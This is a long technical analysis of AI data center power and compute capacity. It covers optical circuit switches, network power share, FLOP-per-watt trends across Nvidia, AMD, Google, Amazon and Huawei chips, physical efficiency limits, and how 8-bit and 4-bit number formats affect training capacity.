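### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch converts incoming light to electricity, reads each packet's destination, and converts the packet back to light. An optical circuit switch skips these steps. In one common design, small mirrors steer the light from one fiber into another, and the switch uses power mainly to control the mirrors. Google has used optical circuit switches to connect its TPUs since TPU v4.

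If an operator replaces the top tier of the 800 Gb/s network with optical circuit switches, each GPU needs one fewer electronic port (14.3 W) and one fewer transceiver (17 W), because light passes straight through the top tier. Thürmer and colleagues, most of whom work at the optics company Salience Labs, project that each optical port will use 1.65 W. The net saving would be about 30 W per GPU, enough to power 1.4% more GPUs.

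Their simulations suggest much larger gains, with energy efficiency up to 119% higher than with electronic switches. But they simulated models generating text for users, on a fast network spanning several racks. Most of the improvement came from higher speed, while power fell only by a factor of 1.33.

However, an optical circuit switch cannot choose a new route for each packet. Repositioning its mirrors takes tens of milliseconds in off-the-shelf products, and badly timed changes leave GPUs waiting. Troch, Lahmer and colleagues (2026) found in *Flux* that planning the changes around the whole training job could make each training step over ten times faster than changing the circuits at fixed intervals. A simpler option is to set the circuits once when a job starts, since training traffic follows a predictable pattern.

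That predictability can also save power without optical switches. *Rail-only* (2023) removes the top tier and keeps only the connections that language model training uses heavily. Even with the least favorable switch size, its design needs three-quarters as many switches for the same performance.

### Will the network's share of power grow?

Estimates of networking's current share of power differ. Lumentum (2024) claims that networks use more than 20% of the power in AI training, compared with about 14% in ordinary cloud data centers. Nvidia says that transceivers alone can use more than 10% of a data center's power. Patel and colleagues estimate 9% for the whole network and about 4% for transceivers.

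*It Is Time to Address Network Power Proportionality* (Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever, 2025) calculates that the network uses 12% of the power in part of an Alibaba cluster with about 15,000 H100s. The paper assumes that the whole server draws only 500 W per GPU, while Nvidia's standard H100 server can draw 1,275 W per GPU. The network averages about 62 W per GPU, which would be roughly 5% of the total with the standard server.

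Lumentum's figure of 20% would be 419 W per GPU in the reference case, more than twice the three-tier estimate. Adding the switches inside the rack and the network cards raises that estimate to about 350 W, or 17%, so the two figures may differ partly because they count different equipment as part of the network.

Network power will probably grow, partly because port speeds are rising faster than transceiver efficiency. The table assumes three tiers of conventional optics and 1.6 Tb/s per GPU in Vera Rubin clusters.

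| System | Port speed | Power per transceiver | Transceiver power per GPU | IT power per GPU | Transceivers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 400 Gb/s | 9 W | 54 W | 1,500 W | 3.6% |
| GB300 | 800 Gb/s | 17 W | 102 W | 2,175 W | 4.7% |
| Vera Rubin | 1.6 Tb/s | 30 W | 180 W | about 3,600 W | 5.0% |

The share rises slowly because the GPUs also use more power in each generation. *Energy-Proportional Data Center Network Architecture Through OS, Switch and Laser Co-design* (2021) projected that transceivers would reach 20% of data center power as servers became more efficient. In AI clusters, power per server has risen instead. Co-packaged optics (CPO) could make the share fall. If the Vera Rubin cluster had CPO in its switches and conventional transceivers only in its servers, the optics would use about 75 W per GPU, or 2%.

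Larger campuses also need more tiers or switches with more ports. A 5 GW campus with the reference hardware would have 1.7 million GPUs, too many for three tiers of 128-port switches. Three tiers would be enough if each switch had at least 190 ports, and Nvidia's largest planned CPO switch has 512.

A bigger increase could come from replacing copper with optical links inside the rack. Copper's short reach limits how many GPUs can share the fastest network, and Patel and colleagues expect large cloud companies to adopt co-packaged optics (CPO) for this network by the end of the decade. Rubin's NVLink carries 14.4 Tb/s per GPU. Sending that over CPO through a single switch would add about 144–180 W of optics per GPU, as much as all the conventional transceivers in the table use. A 2030 forecast that includes optical links within the rack should add this power to server overhead.

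None of these changes would have a large effect on the number of GPUs. Doubling the reference campus's network power from 173 W to 346 W per GPU would reduce the number of GPUs it could hold by about 8%.

### Power used while the network waits

Switches and transceivers use nearly as much power when idle as when busy. Röllin and colleagues measure this with power proportionality, the difference between maximum and idle power divided by maximum power. They assume 85% for servers but only 10% for network equipment, so an idle network still draws 90% of its maximum power.

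In the model, the GPUs compute for 90% of each training step while the network idles, then communicate for the other 10%. A network with 50% proportionality would cut the cluster's power use by about 5%, and one that matched the servers' 85% would cut it by almost 9%. If the model instead used the higher power of a standard H100 server, these savings would fall to about 2% and 3–4%.

The model also suggests that with a fixed power budget and today's equipment, a slower network can make training faster, because the power it saves can run more GPUs. Part of this gain comes from GPUs drawing less power on average while they wait for the slower network, so a campus that sizes its supply for peak demand would not get that part.

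A network that could power down when idle would still help such a campus, because the GPUs draw their peak power while they compute. With 85% proportionality, the 800 Gb/s network would need 26 W per GPU during computation instead of the 173 W reserved for it, so the reference campus could hold up to 7 or 8% more GPUs. The gain would be smaller for the many training programs that send data while the GPUs compute, because the network is then often busy at peak demand.

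Current equipment offers few ways to get this saving. An Ethernet standard from the 2010s lets idle links sleep, but Röllin and colleagues say it lost its appeal as speeds rose and optical links became common. On some routers, ports keep drawing power even after an operator turns them off in software. Röllin and colleagues suggest using optical circuit switches to route a job's traffic through fewer electronic switches, so that the operator can turn off the rest until the job ends.

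## FLOP per watt across chip generations

Changing the chip can double the reference campus's output, while changes to cooling, servers or the network can add at most a few tens of percent. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a gigawatt supports a peak 8-bit rate of about 9.4e20 FLOP/s with H100s, 1.7e21 with GB200 racks and 3.5e21 with Vera Rubin racks.

Energy efficiency is a chip's peak FLOP/s in a given number format divided by its power in watts. A watt is one joule per second, so this is also the number of operations the chip can do per joule.

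Chip-level efficiency is a chip's FLOP/s divided by its TDP, while all-in efficiency divides the same FLOP/s by the all-in power per accelerator. A GPU in the GB200 rack does 5e15 FLOP/s with a TDP of 1,200 W, or 4.2e12 FLOP/s per watt. Its all-in power is 2,930 W, which lowers its efficiency to 1.7e12 FLOP/s per watt. The two efficiencies differ by a factor of 2.44, the product of Epoch AI's three overheads.

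### Efficiency by generation

The table gives dense figures, meaning without sparsity, so numbers from NVIDIA's older data sheets usually need halving to match. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin table lists a sparse speed for 4-bit inference but dense speeds for training, so the training figures don't need halving.

| Accelerator | Rated power | 16-bit peak (1e15 FLOP/s) | 16-bit efficiency (1e12 FLOP/s per watt) | 8-bit efficiency (1e12 FLOP/s per watt) |
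|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 W | 0.31 | 0.78 | no 8-bit floating point |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 0.99 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,000 W | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| GPU in GB200 NVL72 | 1,200 W | 2.50 | 2.08 | 4.17 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,100 W | 2.25 | 2.05 | 4.09 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2,300 W (reported) | 4.00 | 1.74 | 7.61 |
| AMD MI355X | about 1,400 W | 2.52 | 1.80 | 3.60 |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is a source for the B300 and AMD rows. Its 1,100 W figure for the B300 was inferred from a system with several GPUs, and the version in the GB300 rack may use more power. Some entries also rely on the paper's observation that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

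Vera Rubin is an exception to that rule because it is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Its 8-bit efficiency is 83% above the GB200's, but its 16-bit efficiency is lower. Even at the GPU's earlier rating of 1,800 W, it would only match the B200's 16-bit efficiency. A trend measured in 16-bit arithmetic would therefore show no progress from Blackwell to Rubin, although a developer who trains in 8-bit gets nearly twice as many FLOP per watt.

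The B300 shows no gain over the B200 in either format, because NVIDIA put that upgrade's extra speed into 4-bit arithmetic.

The fastest chip is not always the most efficient. AMD's MI355X is 12% faster than the B300 in 16-bit, but its TDP is 27% higher, so it is about 12% less efficient. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* ranked Meta's MTIA chip first in efficiency, at up to 2.1e12 FLOP/s per watt in 16-bit, well ahead of the faster H100.

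Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to compare because their power ratings are often missing. Epoch AI could not find a TDP for Google's TPU v5p, for example. EPRI reports that the TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e, which came out about a year earlier. Amazon rates its Trainium2 at about 1.3e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit, and Project Rainier's site power is 1,125 W per chip. That gives an all-in figure of 1.2e12 FLOP/s per watt, between the H100's 0.9e12 and the GB200's 1.7e12.

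### Why speed rises faster than efficiency

The B200 is 127% faster than the H100, but its TDP is 43% higher, so it does 1.59 times as much arithmetic per watt (2.27 ÷ 1.43). EPRI reports a 62% gain, slightly more than the 59% its own inputs imply. The chips came out about two years apart, so the improvement is 26–27% a year.

Much of the B200's extra speed over the H100 comes from extra silicon. The H100 is a single die of 814 mm², close to the largest that chip-making equipment can print, while the B200 joins two dies in one package. Two H100s would also be twice as fast as one, but they would use twice the power, with no gain in efficiency. Per die, the B200 is 14% faster than an H100 and has a power budget of 500 W instead of 700 W.

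Running a chip at higher power also makes it faster but less efficient. The GB200 rack gives each of its B200 GPUs 1,200 W instead of 1,000 W. The GPU gets 11% faster on 20% more power, so its efficiency falls by 7%. Meta's power caps, described earlier, have the opposite effect, lowering speed and raising efficiency.

Del Sozzo and colleagues took the fastest Nvidia data center GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed rose 68.7% a year while TDP rose 8.6%. Dividing 1.687 by 1.086 gives a gain in FLOP per watt of about 55% a year.

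Vendors sometimes quote much larger gains. NVIDIA has said that the B200 is 25 times as efficient as the H100 for certain inference workloads. EPRI advises comparing chips by peak performance for large training runs, because developers already optimize those runs heavily.

### Where the gains come from

At full speed, an H100 uses about 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects rough estimates of how chips use energy. The operation itself takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5.

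Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, as much energy as the H100 uses for more than 110 operations. The chip can reach its rated efficiency only if it uses each number many times per read.

Matrix units make this reuse possible. Nvidia's first version, the Tensor Core of 2017, multiplied two 4×4 matrices at a time. This takes 64 multiply-and-add steps on 32 input numbers, or two steps per number. Multiplying two 16×16 matrices takes 4,096 steps on 512 numbers, or eight steps per number. Later Tensor Cores handle larger matrices.

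Larger matrix units also spread the overhead of control circuits over more arithmetic. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit work, that is about ten times as many as the multiplier needs, so better design could reduce the overhead a lot.

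Newer manufacturing processes make transistors smaller and shorten the wires between them. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves more energy than shortening the wire by the same percentage. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that the Rubin GPU uses a 3-nanometer process and has 336 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion.

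Future gains from this source look small. In the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. They take the roadmap's supply voltage of 0.6 V as the high end for future chips, compared with about 0.7 V today. If wire length shrinks in proportion to gate spacing, the shorter wires and lower voltage would together cut the energy per wire by about 42%, equivalent to a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. Severalfold gains by 2030 would have to come mostly from chip design, packaging and number formats.

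Better packaging shortens the distance data travels. Nvidia's older dual-chip boards linked their chips through a relatively slow switch on the board, while Blackwell's dies have a direct, power-efficient link inside the package. Since 2016, Nvidia's main data center GPUs have also used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which connects to the chip through a very wide interface.

Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' series of top GPUs, bandwidth per watt grew 19.4% a year, about a third of the rate for 16-bit speed per watt. The efficiency of programs that constantly fetch new data therefore improves less with each chip generation than peak FLOP per watt does.

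### How fast is efficiency improving?

Published estimates range from 26% to 55% a year, mostly because they cover different chips and treat number formats differently.

*Trends in machine learning hardware* (Hobbhahn et al., Epoch AI) gives the lowest estimate of efficiency growth. It found that FLOP per watt doubles every 3.0 years, or grows 26% a year, based on 47 GPUs used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. For leading AI chips, Epoch AI found a doubling every two years, or 40% a year.

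The lower figure is statistically more reliable because it comes from a sample of 47, and its confidence interval is 23–29% per year. But that sample includes GPUs that no frontier developer would choose. The 40% trend covers only nine widely used AI chips, and its interval is 30–60%. Over five years, growth of 30–60% per year would multiply efficiency by 3.7 to 10.5.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured the efficiency of complete installations by dividing their peak 16-bit speed by data center power. The efficiency of the leading systems improved by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025.

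EPRI averages 26% and 40% to get its lower scenario of 33% a year. Its higher scenario of 52% a year adds a one-time doubling from the switch to 8-bit training, spread over five years. Applying the higher scenario to a calculation that already uses 8-bit speeds, as the reference case does, would count the switch twice.

The 55% annual growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues report also includes a change of number format. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware until 2016, so the series uses 32-bit speed for earlier chips. They estimate that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised speed roughly tenfold. Over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14% a year, and without it the trend would be about 37% a year. They defend including the gain because buyers did get the extra speed, and they fault other studies for giving too much weight to rarely used chips. However, a forecast that uses the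 55% rate assumes Nvidia can find another gain of that size.

| Estimate | Chips or systems covered | Growth per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | 47 GPUs, 2010–2023 | 26% | 3.2× |
| EPRI, lower scenario | Average of two chip trends | 33% | 4.2× |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Leading systems, 2019–2025 | 34% | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI | Nine leading AI chips | 40% | 5.4× |
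| EPRI, higher scenario | 33% plus a switch to 8-bit | 52% | 8.1× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Fastest Nvidia GPU each year, 2007–2025 | 55% | 9.1× |

Koomey's law is the observation that computers' energy efficiency doubles at a steady pace. Efficiency grew 55% a year from 1950 to 2000, near the top of the range of estimates, but has grown only about 30% a year since then, near the bottom.

### Checking the trends against announced chips

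Between late 2022, when the H100 began shipping, and mid-2026, the 8-bit performance of Nvidia's chips rose from 2.8e12 to 7.6e12 FLOP/s per watt of chip power, or about 30% a year. Per watt of server power, it rose from 1.6e12 to 5.6e12 FLOP/s, or about 40% a year. The server figure grew faster because servers now use less additional power per watt of chip power, which leaves less to gain from reducing that overhead further.

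Nvidia's plans after Vera Rubin are less certain. Sun's comparison of Nvidia's racks lists a 600 kW rack with 576 dies and an 8-bit speed of 5e18 FLOP/s. That would be 8.3e12 FLOP/s per watt of rack power, 1.5 times Vera Rubin's figure. If the rack arrived in late 2027, the gain since the H100 would be 5.4 times in five years, which matches the trend of 40% a year. A one-year delay would lower the rate to about 32% a year. The comparison is a personal web page that may be out of date, and Vera Rubin's power rating rose before launch, so the 600 kW figure could change too.

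For 2028 to 2030, forecasters mostly extrapolate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, assumes FLOP per watt will grow 35% a year and describes this rate as consistent with the chips vendors had announced. It projects that data center power per H100e will fall from 1.3 kW to 550 W over the forecast period. With the reference case's overheads, a Vera Rubin campus would already need only about 570 W per H100e.

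NVIDIA's planning figures for Vera Rubin imply an all-in efficiency of 7e12 FLOP/s per watt, twice the 3.5e12 that the reference overheads give. The company lists 40,000 GPUs and 7e20 FLOP/s of 8-bit training speed for a 100 MW site. That leaves 2,500 W for each GPU and everything that supports it, but the rack alone is rated at 3,153 W per GPU at its full-power setting, so the GPUs could not all run at full power at once. Yet the 7e20 is 40,000 times the full speed of one GPU. Power-capped GPUs would be somewhat slower, so the real efficiency is probably between 3.5e12 and 7e12 FLOP/s per watt.

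For a campus that already trains in 8-bit, the best-supported range for growth in FLOP per watt on the newest hardware is 33–40% a year. Growth of 50% or more a year would need another change of number format, or another redesign that improves efficiency as much as the Tensor Core did.

### The physical ceiling

Chips cannot become more efficient forever, because a transistor turns some energy into heat every time it switches. Erasing one bit takes at least a few times 1e-21 joules at room temperature, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Practical chips need far more energy to store bits reliably.

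Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient present chip technology could become. They added two energy costs for a single 4-bit operation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The paper samples each input at random many times from a wide range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 V for the voltage. The middle of the resulting estimates is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule.

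A simple multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits, so dividing the 4-bit ceiling by 16 gives a 16-bit ceiling of 2.9e14 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. This estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, which EPRI rounds to a range of 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

On the same scaling, the 8-bit ceiling would be about 150 times Vera Rubin's chip-level efficiency, or about 30 times at the low end. Four more years of 40% annual gains would raise efficiency by only a factor of 3.8. EPRI calculates that reaching even the low limit, a 50-fold improvement, would take 10 years at 50% a year or 15 years at 30%.

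Progress slowed after 2000 and may slow again long before chips reach the ceiling. The estimate covers only digital chips that keep memory and logic separate and lose their switching energy as heat. Chips that recover part of that energy could in principle exceed the ceiling, but Ho and colleagues consider them very hard to build.

### Chips of different ages

A campus running in 2030 may hold chips bought over several years, so its average efficiency will be lower than that of the newest chips. Suppose an operator adds the same amount of power capacity every year for four years and never replaces a chip. If each year's chips are 33% more efficient than the last, the campus averages 69% of the newest chips' efficiency. If they are 40% more efficient, the average is 65%. In both cases, the campus's average efficiency is about 1.3 years behind that of the newest chips.

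Power growth lags further behind growth in computing capacity at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power in 2026, and projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028. Power grows by two-thirds while computing capacity grows 4.5 times. Each of the five buildings has 79 MW of IT power.

| Building | Opening | H100e added | H100e per MW of IT power |
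|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

In 2028 the site would average about 2,290 H100e per megawatt, less than half the figure for its newest building. Applying the newest chips' efficiency to the whole 395 MW would give 2 million H100e, 2.2 times the projected total.

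The last two rows are assumptions about buildings whose land was clear in May 2026 but whose construction had not begun. Epoch AI inferred their chips from Google's likely purchases. The projected rise from building 3 to building 5 is about 86% a year, far above any trend in the table of estimates. Part of the rise is catch-up, because the first building's chips do less computation per watt than H100s. The projection for building 5 is about twice Vera Rubin's 2,460 H100e per megawatt, close to what two years of 40% annual growth would give.

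The worldwide stock of chips also lags behind the newest generation. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data needed over 10 GW. That is roughly 670 W for each of the 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This figure must leave out most of the supporting equipment, since an H100 alone is rated at 700 W. A B300 is rated at about 480 W per H100e, so the average was still close to the H100, although the B300 already brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue.

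An operator short of power can bring older buildings up to the newest chips' FLOP per watt by replacing their chips. Refitting Omaha's first building with the chips projected for the fifth would add about 360,000 H100e without using more electricity, provided the building's power and cooling systems could handle the new racks. Estimates for a campus that fills up over four years should use a FLOP per watt about a third below the newest chip's, while a campus that opens all at once needs no such reduction on its first day.

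### Nvidia and Huawei chips at the same site

US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, and many rely on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares what a 400 MW data center could do with each company's hardware. It assumes a PUE of 1.11 and sets aside 48 MW for ordinary processors and storage, which leaves 312 MW for AI racks.

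An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack draws 145 kW in this calculation, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, draws about 600 kW. The site could therefore power 2,154 Nvidia racks or 520 Huawei systems. Each Huawei system is faster than an Nvidia rack, but the site can power only about a quarter as many.

ChinaTalk estimates the total 16-bit speed at nearly 2.5e20 FLOP/s for Nvidia and 1.3e20 for Huawei, a ratio of 1.9. These totals assume that memory bandwidth limits both systems and that each byte read from memory supports 200 operations. This favors Huawei, whose system has more memory bandwidth relative to its peak speed. At peak speeds of about 1.8e17 FLOP/s per Nvidia rack and 3e17 per Huawei system, the totals are 3.9e20 and 1.6e20, a ratio of 2.5.

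ChinaTalk also says that a site full of Nvidia's older H200 chips would have a higher peak speed than one full of GB200s. This appears to be a sparsity error. ChinaTalk's figures imply that each H200, which is an H100 with more memory, has a 16-bit peak of 2e15 FLOP/s, twice the dense rating. At the dense rating, the site's 236,000 H200s would reach about 2.3e20 FLOP/s, well below the GB200 total.

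An estimate for a real site supports the 2.5-fold gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. The reference campus has about 1,210 per megawatt.

The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028. That would lower the site's average to about 400 H100e per megawatt, while the average at Google's Omaha site rises. Huawei has access only to older, 5–7 nanometer-class manufacturing processes. It plans to compensate by stacking logic circuits vertically, but Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip with this design until 2030.

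## Number formats and what counts as a FLOP

With the same chips and power supply, the reference campus can do 1.7e21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, half as many in 16-bit and twice as many in 4-bit. A campus's FLOP figure therefore means little without its number format, and switching to a narrower format can double the figure without doubling how much the campus can achieve in training.

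### How chips store numbers

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the mantissa, which gives the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers, and more mantissa bits make the gaps between them smaller.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
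|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | 1.008 | about 3e38 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 57,344 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |

The 4-bit format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Multiplying numbers in narrower formats takes less silicon and power. A multiplier combines every mantissa bit of one number with every mantissa bit of the other, so as numbers get fewer bits, the circuit shrinks faster than their width. The same memory and wires can also hold and carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Chip designers use the savings to fit more multipliers into the same silicon and power.

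### Peak speeds and sparsity

The table gives the peak speeds of one GPU in a GB200 rack. The last column gives the total FLOP for the reference run of 100 days on 341,000 of these GPUs, assuming 30% overall utilization in every format.

| Format | Peak FLOP/s | Peak with sparsity | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5e15 | 5e15 | 2.2e27 FLOP |
| 8-bit | 5e15 | 1e16 | 4.4e27 FLOP |
| 4-bit | 1e16 | 2e16 | 8.8e27 FLOP |

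Data-sheet speeds with sparsity are twice as high because they include multiplications that the chip skips. Epoch AI therefore halves Nvidia's 3.958e15 FLOP/s for the H100 to get the 1.98e15 FLOP/s in one H100e. Sparsity works only when two of every four neighboring values are zero, so using it in training would require keeping half of the values at zero while the model is still learning.

Readers may not be able to tell which convention applies from the number on a data sheet. For the GB200 rack, 720 petaFLOP/s is both the 8-bit speed with sparsity and the 4-bit speed without it. The highest speed in the table is eight times the lowest, so choosing the wrong row and column can change the answer more than any cooling or networking assumption.

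The speedup from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit also varies by chip. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports a twofold speedup on the GB200 and a threefold speedup on the GB300.

### Mixed-precision training

Developers who train "in 8-bit" or "in 4-bit" use the narrow format for only part of the work. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication in its linear layers. Each of these layers needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and two in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. In mixed-precision training, the chip rounds the inputs of these multiplications to the narrow format and adds up the products in 32-bit.

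The master copy of the parameters stays in 32-bit because each correction is tiny. If a parameter equals 1 and the correction is 0.001, BF16 rounds the result back to 1 and the correction is lost. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe also uses 16- or 32-bit formats for attention calculations, normalization, and the layers that convert text to numbers and back.

Scaling factors fit the remaining values into the narrow range. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, every block of 16 values shares one 8-bit scaling factor, so each value takes 4.5 bits of storage. The software chooses the factor so that the largest value in the block becomes 6. If that value is 0.012, the factor is 0.002. A smaller value of 0.0007 then becomes 0.35, which rounds to 0.5 and decodes to 0.001. The error is large, but the value stays nonzero. If the block also contained an outlier of 0.12, the factor would be 0.02 and the small value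 would round to zero.

Small blocks limit the damage from an outlier to its 15 neighbors. Before rounding, the recipe also applies a random Hadamard transform to some values, a reversible operation that spreads each outlier over many values. For gradients, it uses stochastic rounding, in which 2.25 rounds to 2 three-quarters of the time and to 3 otherwise. The rounding errors then average out over many steps instead of all pushing the model in one direction.

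### Evidence from 8-bit and 4-bit training runs

Researchers usually judge a number format by its effect on loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, mostly in 8-bit. In its technical report, DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and their losses stayed within 0.25% of each other. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit earlier that year, when Epoch AI still treated the move to 8-bit as a future gain.

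NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4-bit precision on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained in 8-bit. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on average in math and about three points worse in coding, though NVIDIA suspects the coding gap is noise.

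This experiment tested accuracy, not speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA's earlier work simulated NVFP4 by rounding values to 4-bit and multiplying them in 16-bit. Its newer models use the chips' 4-bit circuits. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one such model, with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. In a related test on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many gradients of exactly zero as 16-bit training, probably because very small values rounded to zero.

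*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger run, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, and calls it the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training to its authors' knowledge. The model uses 55 billion parameters per token, and the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6.6e24 FLOP of training compute. The reference campus could do almost 700 times as much in its 100 days, so nobody has publicly tested 4-bit training near the scale of a gigawatt campus.

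NVIDIA had no version of Ultra trained entirely in 16-bit, so at three points in the run its engineers copied the model, switched the copy to 16-bit and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This test may understate the gap, because each copy had already done most of its learning in 4-bit. For the copies made after 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap was slightly wider at the end of the test than at the start.

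Ultra's training also broke down twice. The first time, engineers had reduced the precision of some gradient sums from 32-bit to 16-bit to save network traffic, and restoring 32-bit fixed the problem. They never found the cause of the second breakdown, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to 16-bit did not fix it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not sustaining the problem, though it could still have done damage earlier.

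In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) also trained 16-bit versions of their models for comparison, each on a trillion tokens. With their best 4-bit recipe, the final loss was just under 1.2% higher than in 16-bit for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81% higher for a 30-billion-parameter model. These runs kept the last 15% of the network in 16-bit. When the researchers put every layer of the smaller model in 4-bit, training failed after about 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first and that the ranking settled only well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to a frontier run.

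### Does switching to 4-bit double a campus's capacity?

Switching the reference campus from 8-bit to 4-bit training doubles its peak FLOP/s, but training speeds up by less than that if 15% of the network has to stay in a wider format. If arithmetic is spread evenly over the layers and an all-8-bit run takes 1 unit of time, the 4-bit layers take 0.425 units. If the other layers run in 8-bit, they take 0.15 units, and the whole run is 1.74 times as fast as the all-8-bit run. If they run in 16-bit, they take 0.30 units, and the whole run is 1.38 times as fast.

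One way to measure capacity is to count raw operations. A model needs about the same number of operations per token in any format, so a campus that runs 1.74 times as fast can train the same model on 1.74 times as many tokens in the same time. The raw count is practical because an outsider can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of data, and it does not change when someone invents a better rounding method.

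The case for discounting low-precision FLOP is that people care about training FLOP mainly because more of it produces better models. If a 4-bit run needs extra tokens to reach the same loss, some of its operations only make up for rounding errors. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) expresses the penalty as a smaller "effective parameter count", meaning a low-precision model performs like a smaller model in high precision.

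NVIDIA's comparison of two 4-bit formats provides a rough estimate of how much extra compute offsets a higher loss. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4, which uses larger blocks and coarser scaling factors than NVFP4, had a loss about 2.5% above the 16-bit version, compared with 1.5% for NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If offsetting each percentage point of loss takes 1.36 times as many tokens, the published gaps imply the following gains from switching the campus from 8-bit to 4-bit.

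| Experiment | Loss gap | Extra tokens to close it | Net gain, other layers in 8-bit | Net gain, other layers in 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.4% | 13% | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | 0.81% | 28% | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 1.2% | 45% | 1.2× | 0.95× |
| NVIDIA, 12 billion parameters | 1.5% | 59% | 1.1× | 0.9× |

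On these figures, the 4-bit campus would do the equivalent of between 3.8e27 and 6.8e27 FLOP of 8-bit training, compared with 4.4e27 before the switch and 8.8e27 if calculated from its peak speed. The top of the range is optimistic because Ultra kept several other kinds of layer in wider formats, which would reduce its gain in speed. A GB300 campus would do better, since its 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as its 8-bit.

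The exchange rate is the weakest part of this estimate because it comes from one model at one size. Loss also falls more slowly as training grows, so closing a 1% gap on a frontier run would probably take more than 36% extra tokens. The loss gap could exaggerate the harm, since the test scores barely differ, but those scores are too noisy to settle this. When Agrusa and colleagues repeated the same 4-bit run three times, average coding scores varied by about 6%.

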